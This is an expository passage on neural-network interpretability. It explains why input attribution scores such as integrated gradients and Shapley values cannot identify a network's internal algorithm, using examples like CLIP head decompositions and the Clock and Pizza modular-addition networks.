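c(i, l, h) = attention to patch i × what the head copies from patch i

Each term is a vector, and its dot product with the vector for a text such as "a photo of a dog" gives a score. Adding up these scores over all patches gives a score for each head, and adding them up over all heads and layers gives a heatmap of the patches.

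Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers make nearly all of the direct contribution. They labeled each head in these layers with the descriptions, from a set of about 3,500, that best captured how its output varied between images. Some heads specialized in colors, shapes, numbers of objects or places, though others had no clear role. On one picture, the strongest description for a head that specialized in geographic location was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it were those showing the Eiffel Tower. An ordinary heatmap could have highlighted the tower, and a head score could have shown that the location head was active, but only the joint score connects the head's output to the tower.

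The evidence for these joint scores consists of examples. The measured results use the sums:

- **Head scores:** Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. On the combination of bird and background that it found hardest, one CLIP model was right 48% of the time. After Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of the location heads with their averages, it was right 73% of the time. Doing the same to ten random heads gave 58% in the best of five trials. For a larger model the gain was much smaller, from 37% to 43%.
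- **Patch scores:** when they used the heatmaps to separate objects from backgrounds, they classified 75% of pixels correctly, against 70% for the best of the six other methods they tested.

Like direct logit attribution, the decomposition covers only direct effects. By the last four layers, earlier attention heads have already moved information between patches, so the token at a patch's position may contain information from elsewhere in the image. The rows therefore represent positions in the late layers rather than the original pixels. *DePass* (2025) describes a method for language models that splits each token's state into one part per input token at the first layer and carries the parts forward through the network, so that the final parts add up to the logit. The method can also split the states by component.

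*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the CLIP method doesn't apply directly to vision transformers with other forms of attention. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, adapted the method to a version of CLIP that has a transformer-style attention layer only at the end. They split the output by neuron, head and patch, which shows differences between heads that a sum over heads would hide. One neuron, for example, was most active for butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it.

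They also measured how much the finer split matters. Keeping the top 20% of neuron-head pairs and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. Accuracy was nearly 38 points higher when they kept the top 10% of pairs than when they kept the top 10% of whole neurons. Both keep the same number of terms, so the difference comes from choosing individual routes through the network.

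### What the shared techniques imply

Conductance and the CLIP decomposition support Zhang and colleagues' view that the two kinds of attribution use the same techniques. If they are right, researchers can transfer methods from one field to the other. They list some that nobody seems to have transferred yet. For example, second derivatives can score pairs of inputs that act together, but they had not been applied to components.

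The weaknesses of input attribution methods also carry over to components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applied several input methods to the attention heads and MLPs of language models, and measured how well the top-scoring components preserved the correct answer. Integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20 on four arithmetic tasks, while gradient × input scored 0.14 on each of them, possibly because of saturation. The two were about equal on grammar tasks. A new method that learns its scores did better than all the input methods on every task, so input methods work on components but aren't necessarily the best choice.

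The two kinds of score can carry different information even when they come from the same technique. The same formula gives networks A and B identical input scores but different component scores, because adding up a table by rows discards different information than adding it up by columns. Zhang and colleagues accept this and describe the kinds of attribution as complementary. In their example, the input scores for a prediction show no reliance on a sensitive attribute, while component attribution uncovers neurons that encode a biased pattern. This could happen in a network like B if the attribute acts through two routes that cancel for one person but not for another.

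## Why can input scores not identify the algorithm?

A network's algorithm determines its function, and for methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, the function determines the input scores. But many algorithms compute the same function, and many functions get the same scores at a particular input. More scores can distinguish between those functions, but not between algorithms that compute the same function.

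### From scores back to the function

Suppose a network has two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It might output 1 only when both inputs are 1, output 1 when at least one input is 1, or output their average. The table gives Shapley values against the baseline (0, 0), where all three functions output 0.

| | Both needed | Either suffices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
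| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input at (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scores at (1, 1) are the same for all three functions, which is a small case of the problem behind the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. The scores differ at (1, 0), where x₁ scores 0 if both inputs are needed, 1 if either suffices, and 1/2 for the average. In general, adding up a complete method's scores at each input x recovers the whole function, up to the constant f(x′).

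### From the function back to the algorithm

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires a method to give such networks identical input scores. Lundstrom and colleagues note that any method defined on the function alone satisfies the axiom. Occlusion, the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME all satisfy it.

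For these methods, a short proof shows that input scores can't identify the algorithm. The method computes its scores from the function f, the input x and the baseline x′. Take two networks that compute f by different algorithms. Whatever x and x′ are, the method returns the same scores for both networks. Now suppose someone has a rule that names the algorithm on the basis of scores. The rule may use millions of inputs, many baselines and several invariant methods, and may choose each input in light of the scores so far. It still receives the same evidence from both networks and gives the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. If the rule involves chance, then

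P(correct for one network) + P(correct for the other) ≤ 1

and a coin flip between the two algorithms does equally well.

### Two tax forms

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g are like two tax forms, with x₁ as income, x₂ as deductions and 1 as a tax-free allowance. Both compute taxable income, which can't be negative. Form f subtracts the allowance and the deductions, then replaces a negative result with 0. Form g subtracts the allowance, replaces a negative result with 0, then subtracts the deductions and again replaces a negative result with 0.

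If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, and the rest of the calculation is the same. If x₁ is less than 1, the first expression is negative and the second is 0. Subtracting ReLU(x₂), which is never negative, leaves at most 0, so both networks output 0. The networks therefore give the same output for every input, but their intermediate values can differ. For an income of 0.5 and no deductions, f has −0.5 before the last step and g has 0.

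Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients uses the straight line from the baseline to the input, which consists of the points (3α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The output at each point is ReLU(2α − 1), which is 0 on the first half of the line. On the second half, the slope is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Both networks therefore get scores of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5 for x₂.

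DeepLIFT uses the intermediate values. In f, the value before the last ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/2 for both inputs. In g, x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2 and the ReLU applied to it goes from 0 to 2, so x₁ gets a multiplier of 2/3. The last ReLU has a multiplier of 1, because the value before it and the output both go from 0 to 1. The scores for g are therefore 3 × 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

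| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, no share for constants | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, constants take their share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distinguishes the networks only if it assigns no relevance to the constants, as in the rule that You and colleagues give. If it assigns the constants their share, LRP on a ReLU network is the same as gradient × input, which depends only on the function the network computes.

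Sundararajan and colleagues explain the difference by the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for ratios of finite changes. With one input and one intermediate amount, the ratios multiply correctly because the intermediate change cancels. The rule can fail for ratios when several inputs combine at a nonlinear step. In f, income and deductions share the multiplier of the last ReLU, while in g the ReLU that flattens the slope applies to income alone.

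Gradients computed at different brightness levels do not show the order in which a network processes features. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) brightened an image in steps from black to its normal intensity and computed an image classifier's gradients at each step. The gradients highlighted strong, distinctive patterns at low brightness and subtler ones at higher brightness. The researchers speculated that the network first recognizes distinctive features and then fine-tunes its prediction with weaker ones. But each step was a separate run on a brighter image, and a network that computed the same function by processing all the patterns at once would produce the same sequence.

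### Methods that use the network's interior

The proof doesn't cover methods that violate implementation invariance. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that LRP and related methods "integrate the internal structure of the model into the explanation process", and presents this as a strength. If these methods' scores change with the algorithm, perhaps the scores can identify it.

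In one example, input scores nearly identify the algorithm. You and colleagues consider the product of three inputs, which a network can compute as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between factors, so it gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 for (x₁x₂)x₃ and 12, 6 and 6 for x₁(x₂x₃). (Occlusion with zeros gives every input a score of 24 in both cases.) Someone who already knows that the network multiplies three inputs in pairs could infer the order from the AttnLRP scores, because the input with a score of 12 was multiplied last.

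Without such knowledge, we can infer little from a difference in scores about what differs inside the networks. DeepLIFT gives scores of 2 and −1 for form g, but it would give the same scores for the weighted sum (2/3)x₁ − x₂, which involves no clipping.

A large difference in scores may also come from a trivial difference between the networks. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four images in a grid and connected a classifier to only one of them. They then inserted a layer with two extra neurons, which summed activations from the three disconnected images with opposite signs, so they canceled out and the output stayed the same. A common LRP rule passes relevance only to positive contributions. If the connected image contributes 1 and the extra neurons contribute 99 and −99, the rule gives 99% of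 the relevance to images that can't affect the output. In their test on a standard image classifier, almost all the relevance moved to the disconnected images.

Conversely, the scores may stay the same when the algorithm changes. DeepLIFT with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores at every input for the two networks that compute min(x₁, x₂). Neither network has biases, so every activation is 0 at the baseline and each ReLU gets a multiplier of 0 or 1, as with ordinary gradients.

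Some methods that compute input scores by working backward through the network's internal layers are still largely insensitive to those layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tested for this by replacing trained weights with random ones and checking whether the heatmap changed. Of the eight methods it lists, including LRP, only DeepLIFT passed.

Researchers who work on LRP often treat its dependence on the implementation as a nuisance. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) remove some of this dependence by rewriting a network in a standard form before scoring. They mainly deal with batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales activations by fixed amounts once training is over. If a linear layer computes 4x + 1 and the next step subtracts 3 and divides by 2, a single layer that computes 2x − 1 can replace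 both. Rewriting networks this way generally improved the explanations, though the effect depended on which aspect of quality they measured. It also makes the scores less dependent on how a developer built the network, and so less informative about the steps the network takes.

### Scores for combinations of inputs

A list of one score per input leaves out how the inputs work together. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that importance scores "have no way to represent these interactions". One can add scores for pairs. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, a simple interaction score for a pair is

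v(both) − v(only x₁) − v(only x₂) + v(neither)

At (1, 1), this score is 1 if both inputs are needed, −1 if either suffices and 0 for the average, so it separates the three functions that had the same Shapley values. For a larger set S, the score is v(S) minus the scores of all smaller sets within S. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ scores, counting the empty set, and adding the scores of S and all smaller sets within it recovers v(S). For the seven tokens of the Dursley prompt, the scores would contain the same information as 128 runs of the model, one for each way to mix the prompt with the reference text.

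Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid running every mixture by applying integrated gradients to its own scores. Since the score of input i is itself a function of the inputs, one can ask how much input j contributed to it:

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

with the second derivative evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′). For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the interaction is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and for the average it is 0, although each input scores 1/2 in both cases. The second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero wherever they exist, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation.

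A transformer classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive, while a convolutional network classified it as negative. The transformer had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", but the convolutional network's interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions explain the two predictions better than word scores could, because they show that only the transformer picked up the negation.

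It still doesn't reveal how the transformer handles negation. Consider "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

Counting: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Comparing: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The counting network adds the inputs and cancels the total when it reaches 2, while the comparing network measures how far apart the inputs are. At (1, 1), both networks have subset scores of 1 for each input and −2 for the pair. The scores must match because they are calculated only from the values v(S), which are outputs of the function that both networks compute. The same holds for sets of any size.

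### Networks that are almost equivalent

Two separately trained networks will hardly ever compute exactly the same function, so the proof does not guarantee that their scores will be identical. Any difference in their scores is still due to a difference between the functions they compute.

The counting and comparing networks agree whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, but at (0.5, 0.5) the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. If (0.5, 0.5) is the baseline, the scores of a complete method at (1, 0) add up to 1 − 1 = 0 for the counting network and 1 − 0 = 1 for the comparing network. A user could tell which network is which from these sums, or by simply running both at (0.5, 0.5), but either way they would need to know beforehand which algorithm outputs 1 there.

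The size of a difference in scores isn't a reliable guide either. Suppose a developer adds the term 0.001 · sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a network. No output changes by more than 0.001. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where x₁ and x₂ are equal, the term has a slope of 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂, so the integrated gradients score for x₁ rises by 1 and the score for x₂ falls by 1. Occlusion scores, which are differences between two outputs, change by at most 0.002. This example is contrived, but Sarpong and Commey report that adversaries can produce arbitrary heatmaps with negligible changes to the prediction.

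Small differences in behavior can still be evidence about algorithms, as Marr thought. A network that evaluates nested arithmetic recursively must store an intermediate result for each open bracket, so one might expect it to make more mistakes on deeply nested expressions than one that keeps a running total. This inference needs a theory of how each algorithm fails. Input scores may help a researcher find revealing mistakes, but the evidence comes from the network's outputs.

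### Knowing the architecture

People who use input scores usually know something about the network, such as its type and layer sizes. This knowledge can rule out so many candidate algorithms that the argument fails.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that input gradients at chosen inputs are enough to reconstruct a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A small example shows why gradients reveal so much. Suppose the network computes

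ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (1, 2) only the first unit is active, and the gradient is (2, 1). At (2, 1) both are active, and the gradient is (3, 0). The difference, (1, −1), gives the weights of the second unit. One can recover the units one after another by finding where the gradient jumps.

According to *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, the number of gradients needed grows as h log h for h hidden units, if the units meet certain independence conditions. It doesn't depend on the number of inputs d, whereas the number of queries needed with labels alone grows at least as fast as d × h. Milli and colleagues trained a copy of a small handwritten-digit network to 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries using labels alone. For larger image classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten, at a lower target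 accuracy. However, a copy can reach these accuracies without having the original's weights.

Similar mathematical results exist for deeper networks. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that if two networks have the same layer sizes, meet certain conditions and compute the same function, their weights are the same up to reordering the neurons in a layer and rescaling a neuron's weights, for example by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) shows that most architectures of this type have some weight settings that the function determines up to these changes. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that for a single layer of attention heads, apart from a negligible set of exceptions, the only weight changes that preserve the function are reordering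 the heads and changing the coordinates in which each head works.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) has a related result for the last layer before the output. Under standard assumptions, if two models behave the same, an invertible linear map plus a constant turns one model's activations in that layer into the other's. So if a linear formula can read a property from that layer in one model, another linear formula can read it from the same layer in the other. But this doesn't show how either model computed the property.

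These results limit the argument. If the architecture is known and the weights meet the conditions, scores at enough inputs determine the function, and the function determines the network. In principle, input scores could then identify the algorithm.

The two tax forms don't meet these conditions, though. Both fit the same architecture, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and neither reordering nor rescaling turns one into the other. Subtracting 0.3 of the allowance before the first clipping and the remaining 0.7 after it would also give the same function, as would any other split. After small changes to the other weights, the allowance could still be split in different ways without affecting the function.

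Moreover, reconstructing a large model from a vast number of gradients would produce only its weights, which its developer already has. Identifying the algorithm would still require studying the model's internals. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) lists as an open question which internal observations or interventions can distinguish between attention networks that compute the same function.

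### When the implementation shouldn't matter

Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their scores ignore the implementation. A method without this property may be sensitive to what they call "unimportant aspects of the models". They point out that an architecture often has more weights than it needs, so two settings of the weights can give the same function, and chance may decide which one training reaches. If a bank replaces its lending model with one that would make the same decision about every applicant, whatever their circumstances, it would be odd for the bank to start giving applicants different reasons.

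"Gradients of Counterfactuals" (2016) and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) aim to explain how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. The 2016 paper considers examining a network the way one examines a program written by a person, but says this "seems hard" and tests the network with modified inputs instead. The 2017 paper lists "the logic employed by the network" among the things it doesn't address.

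*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that without it, the scores might carry information about the implementation, such as the architecture. The applicant has no use for this information, but a researcher who wants to know the algorithm needs some of it.

Input scores can still rule algorithms out, because a network can't be running an algorithm that computes a different function from its own. Suppose the claim is that a model completes the Dursley prompt only by copying the token after the earlier "Durs". If replacing that token leaves the logit of "ley" unchanged, the claim is false. If the logit falls sharply, the claim may be true, but the model could also be running any other algorithm that would produce the same fall. The proof doesn't establish how many such algorithms there are, or whether training ever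 produces more than one of them.

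## Do trained networks that behave alike compute alike?

Training can produce different algorithms for the same task. The best-studied example is modular addition, where the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, as on a clock face. With p = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 59. The networks take two numbers a and b as tokens and output 59 logits, one for each possible sum c. The highest logit is the answer. Zhong and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the 3,481 pairs and kept only the networks that got every remaining pair right.

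### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. The embedding of a contains the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that can differ between trained networks. If k = 1, the numbers lie around the circle in order, as on a clock.

Nanda and colleagues had found the first algorithm, the Clock, by reverse-engineering a transformer:

1. Place a and b on the circle, at the angles wa and wb.
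2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Take the dot product of the resulting point with the point for each c.

The logit of c is then cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza works inside the circle:

1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. Its distance from the center is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and its angle is w(a + b)/2 or the opposite of that.
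3. Double the midpoint's angle and keep its distance. Doubling gives w(a + b) in either case.
4. Take the dot product with the point for each c.

The logit of c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the angles are 300° and 90°. The Clock adds them to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle of 1. The Pizza's midpoint is at 15°, 0.26 from the center, and doubling that angle also gives 30°.

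The Clock has to multiply two signals, which attention heads can do because they multiply attention weights by values. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). It can double an angle t with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The Pizza's weakness is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the center of the circle, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. When p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get small logits. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because a pair nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

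### Which networks learn which algorithm

Of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the transformer with ordinary attention learned the Clock, and the one whose attention weights were fixed at a constant learned the Pizza. They then trained many networks that mixed the two kinds of attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Architecture doesn't fully determine which algorithm a network learns, though, since after several tries they also trained a wide transformer with ordinary attention that learned the Pizza.

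Only 34% of the accurate one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, had circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks for later work.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the logits

SHAP can't distinguish these networks from one another if the output to explain is whether the answer is correct. Let c be the correct sum of a and b, and let the output be 1 if the network answers c and 0 otherwise. An absent operand takes each of the p values with equal probability.

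| Operands known | Probability of the answer c |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/p |
| a only | 1/p |
| b only | 1/p |
| Both | 1 |

Knowing a alone doesn't help, because only one of the p possible values of b leads to c. The Shapley value of a averages over the two orders in which the operands can become known:

½ · (1/p − 1/p) + ½ · (1 − 1/p) = (1 − 1/p)/2

The same holds for b. For p = 59, each operand scores about 0.49, whatever the two numbers are. Every network that adds correctly gets these scores, including one that looks up the answer in a table.

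The scores do differ if the output is the logit of the correct sum. With a single circle, this logit is always 1 in the Clock and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in the Pizza. It averages to 0 over random operands in both, and a and b turn out to be worth the same on their own, so each scores half the logit. These are the scores for k = 1 and p = 59:

| Operands | Score of each in the Clock | Score of each in the Pizza |
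|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 25 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 and 39 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The proof that equivalent networks get identical scores doesn't apply here, because the networks' logits are different functions of a and b, even though the highest logit is always in the same place. But SHAP adds nothing to the comparison, because its scores are the logits divided by two and a user could compare the logits directly.

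### How input gradients and logits told the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms with two measures based on input gradients and output logits.

**Gradient symmetricity** is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and their similarity is 1. In the Clock, the gradient for a points at the angle w(c − b) and the gradient for b at w(c − a). Their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to about 0 over random pairs. The network with constant attention scored 0.99 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33. Because 0.33 is well above 0, the network with ordinary attention probably follows the Clock formula only roughly.

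**Distance irrelevance** measures whether the logit of the correct sum depends on a − b. It groups the pairs by their difference and computes

average standard deviation within a group / standard deviation over all pairs

In an ideal Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same logit, so the measure is 0. If the difference has no influence, logits vary about as much among pairs with the same difference as they do overall, and the measure is close to 1. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

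The measures can distinguish the networks because they use information beyond the networks' answers. One uses the size of the logits, and the other uses the effect of changing the embeddings slightly, which produces vectors that don't correspond to any actual number.

These tests also depend on knowing the candidate algorithms in advance. Zhong and colleagues could derive the asymmetry of the Clock's gradients because Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the Clock's formula from a network's internals. On its own, a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 suggests only that the two embeddings enter the computation as a sum, and many algorithms could begin that way. Zhong and colleagues also had to inspect the embeddings to exclude the non-circular networks. Some of the best evidence for the Pizza came from intervening on the network. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings, the Pizza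 formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Logits can point to the wrong algorithm even when both candidates are known. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied a transformer with constant attention, and the Clock formula fitted its logits better than the Pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). They found the reason in the neurons. Besides its main frequency, each neuron usually responds weakly to twice that frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). The term helps most where the Pizza is weakest. If its weight were 0.4, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) would change as follows:

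| Angle between a and b | Pizza alone | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.6 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.4 |

The extra term makes the logits depend much less on a − b, as in a Clock, but the network still averages the embeddings. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the contribution from the absolute-value part of the ReLUs, the Pizza formula fitted better (0.99 against 0.85).

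### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, so it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. This works because 91 = 7 × 13, whereas 59 is prime and can't be split up this way.

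A neuron can still do something similar. If its input follows a wave with frequency k, it is active for a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for k, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Neurons for one circle raise the outputs for the correct sum and its neighbors on that circle. Those neighbors are mostly different on other circles, so the correct sum gets the highest total when the network adds the contributions from several circles.

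Few circles are necessary. Suppose that each of m circles adds cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit of c, so that the correct sum gets m. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are random, every wrong answer falls short by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five circles are enough. The number needed grows only logarithmically with p, and the trained Clock and Pizza networks followed the same pattern.

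They tested the account by replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, including Clocks and Pizzas. Many networks remained fully accurate, though later layers of transformers needed waves in a + b as well as in a and b separately. When p was 66, which has divisors other than 1 and itself, networks of every architecture tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

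This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but the shared description is broad. Any neuron that follows a single wave is active on an approximate coset, and McCracken and colleagues say that their proof of this is simple because they chose the definition to fit what the networks learn. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search procedure but store their data differently. But the Clock multiplies coordinates, while the Pizza finds a midpoint. If an algorithm consists of the intermediate quantities and the steps between them, these are different algorithms, and they are the same only in a coarser description that leaves out how a network combines the two angles.

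*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar view. Two input numbers correspond to two points on circles, which the network has to map to one point on a circle. The paper's hypothesis is that the architectures all compute this map but divide it into steps with different intermediate representations. People who agree on how each network works could still describe this as either one solution or several algorithms.

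Finer distinctions are possible too. Yip and colleagues explain how the MLP in a Pizza doubles the angle. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and the total area is

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running over a full turn. A network that doubled the angle by some other method would still be a Pizza. So whether two networks run the same algorithm depends on which intermediate quantities one counts, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which sums are most at risk of error needs to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. The coarser account is enough to predict how many circles a network will need for a larger p.

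Networks can use different numbers of neurons to run the same algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training on modular addition (p = 31) with a version that gave every neuron's gradient the same size. Judging by the weights that leave each neuron, the ordinary networks effectively used 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, while the equal-gradient networks used 254. Both still added angles on circles, and the paper's checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. Test accuracy was 99.8% for the ordinary networks and 97.6% for the equal-gradient ones. Scores for individual neurons would differ a great deal between these networks, despite the shared algorithm.

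### When can an experiment settle the question?

The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two tiny systems that behave the same but are organized differently inside. One is a recurrent network of four units, each on or off. At every update, each unit computes, with occasional errors, whether an odd number of the other three are on. The other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it, also with errors. The input is the first unit's starting value, and the experimenter reads the output after two updates.

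In the recurrent network, the output unit combines three results, and each starting value except the input enters twice and cancels. Without errors, both systems would therefore copy the input. With the error rates He and colleagues chose, the output equals the input about 58% of the time in both. But the systems differ in integrated information, roughly how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, which is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. The two systems cannot be distinguished by input-output trials at this delay, however many are run, but recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

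He and colleagues generalize this into a condition for when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. An experiment consists of actions, such as setting a unit and recording another. For each action, one compares the probabilities of the outcomes in the actual system with those in a rival system for which the claim is false. Their measure is the information distance to the closest rival:

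D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σ wₐ · KL(outcomes of a in the system ‖ outcomes of a in the rival) ]

Here wₐ is the share of trials spent on action a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If D* is 0, either some rival is indistinguishable from the system or there are rivals arbitrarily close to it. Any test that accepts false claims with probability at most α then also accepts this true claim with probability at most α, however long it runs. If D* is positive, any such test that is certain to eventually accept the claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. He and colleagues give a test that approaches this minimum as α approaches 0.

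The condition applies, for example, to the claim that a network runs the Clock. If the experimenter reads only the answers, D* is 0, because a Pizza network gives the same answers. If the experimenter reads the logits, D* is positive as long as the Pizza is the only rival. But if the rivals include networks that compute exactly the same logits as the Clock by other steps, D* is 0 again. The condition therefore shows how much the evidence depends on which algorithms one considers possible.

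### Counting the components that carry an answer

He and colleagues also looked for differences between trained networks. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to output after each digit of a binary sequence whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units stored this information, they replaced some units' values with those from a run on another sequence, then continued with new digits. The swap succeeded if the output then matched the output for the other sequence followed by the new digits. The smallest set of units with a success rate above 90% had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

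They did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. The task was a version of the names task from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where the correct answer is the name that isn't repeated. They replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt that repeated the other name. The table gives the success rates of the best sets among the 14 most influential heads.

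| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 38% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 48% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

All six models rank the correct name higher at least 98.9% of the time. The number of heads needed depends partly on the cutoff, since the five retrained models all need two heads at 90% but differ at 95%. In one of the small recurrent networks, accuracy stayed at 100% between two points in training, but the count fell from four units to three because a set of three had just passed 90%.

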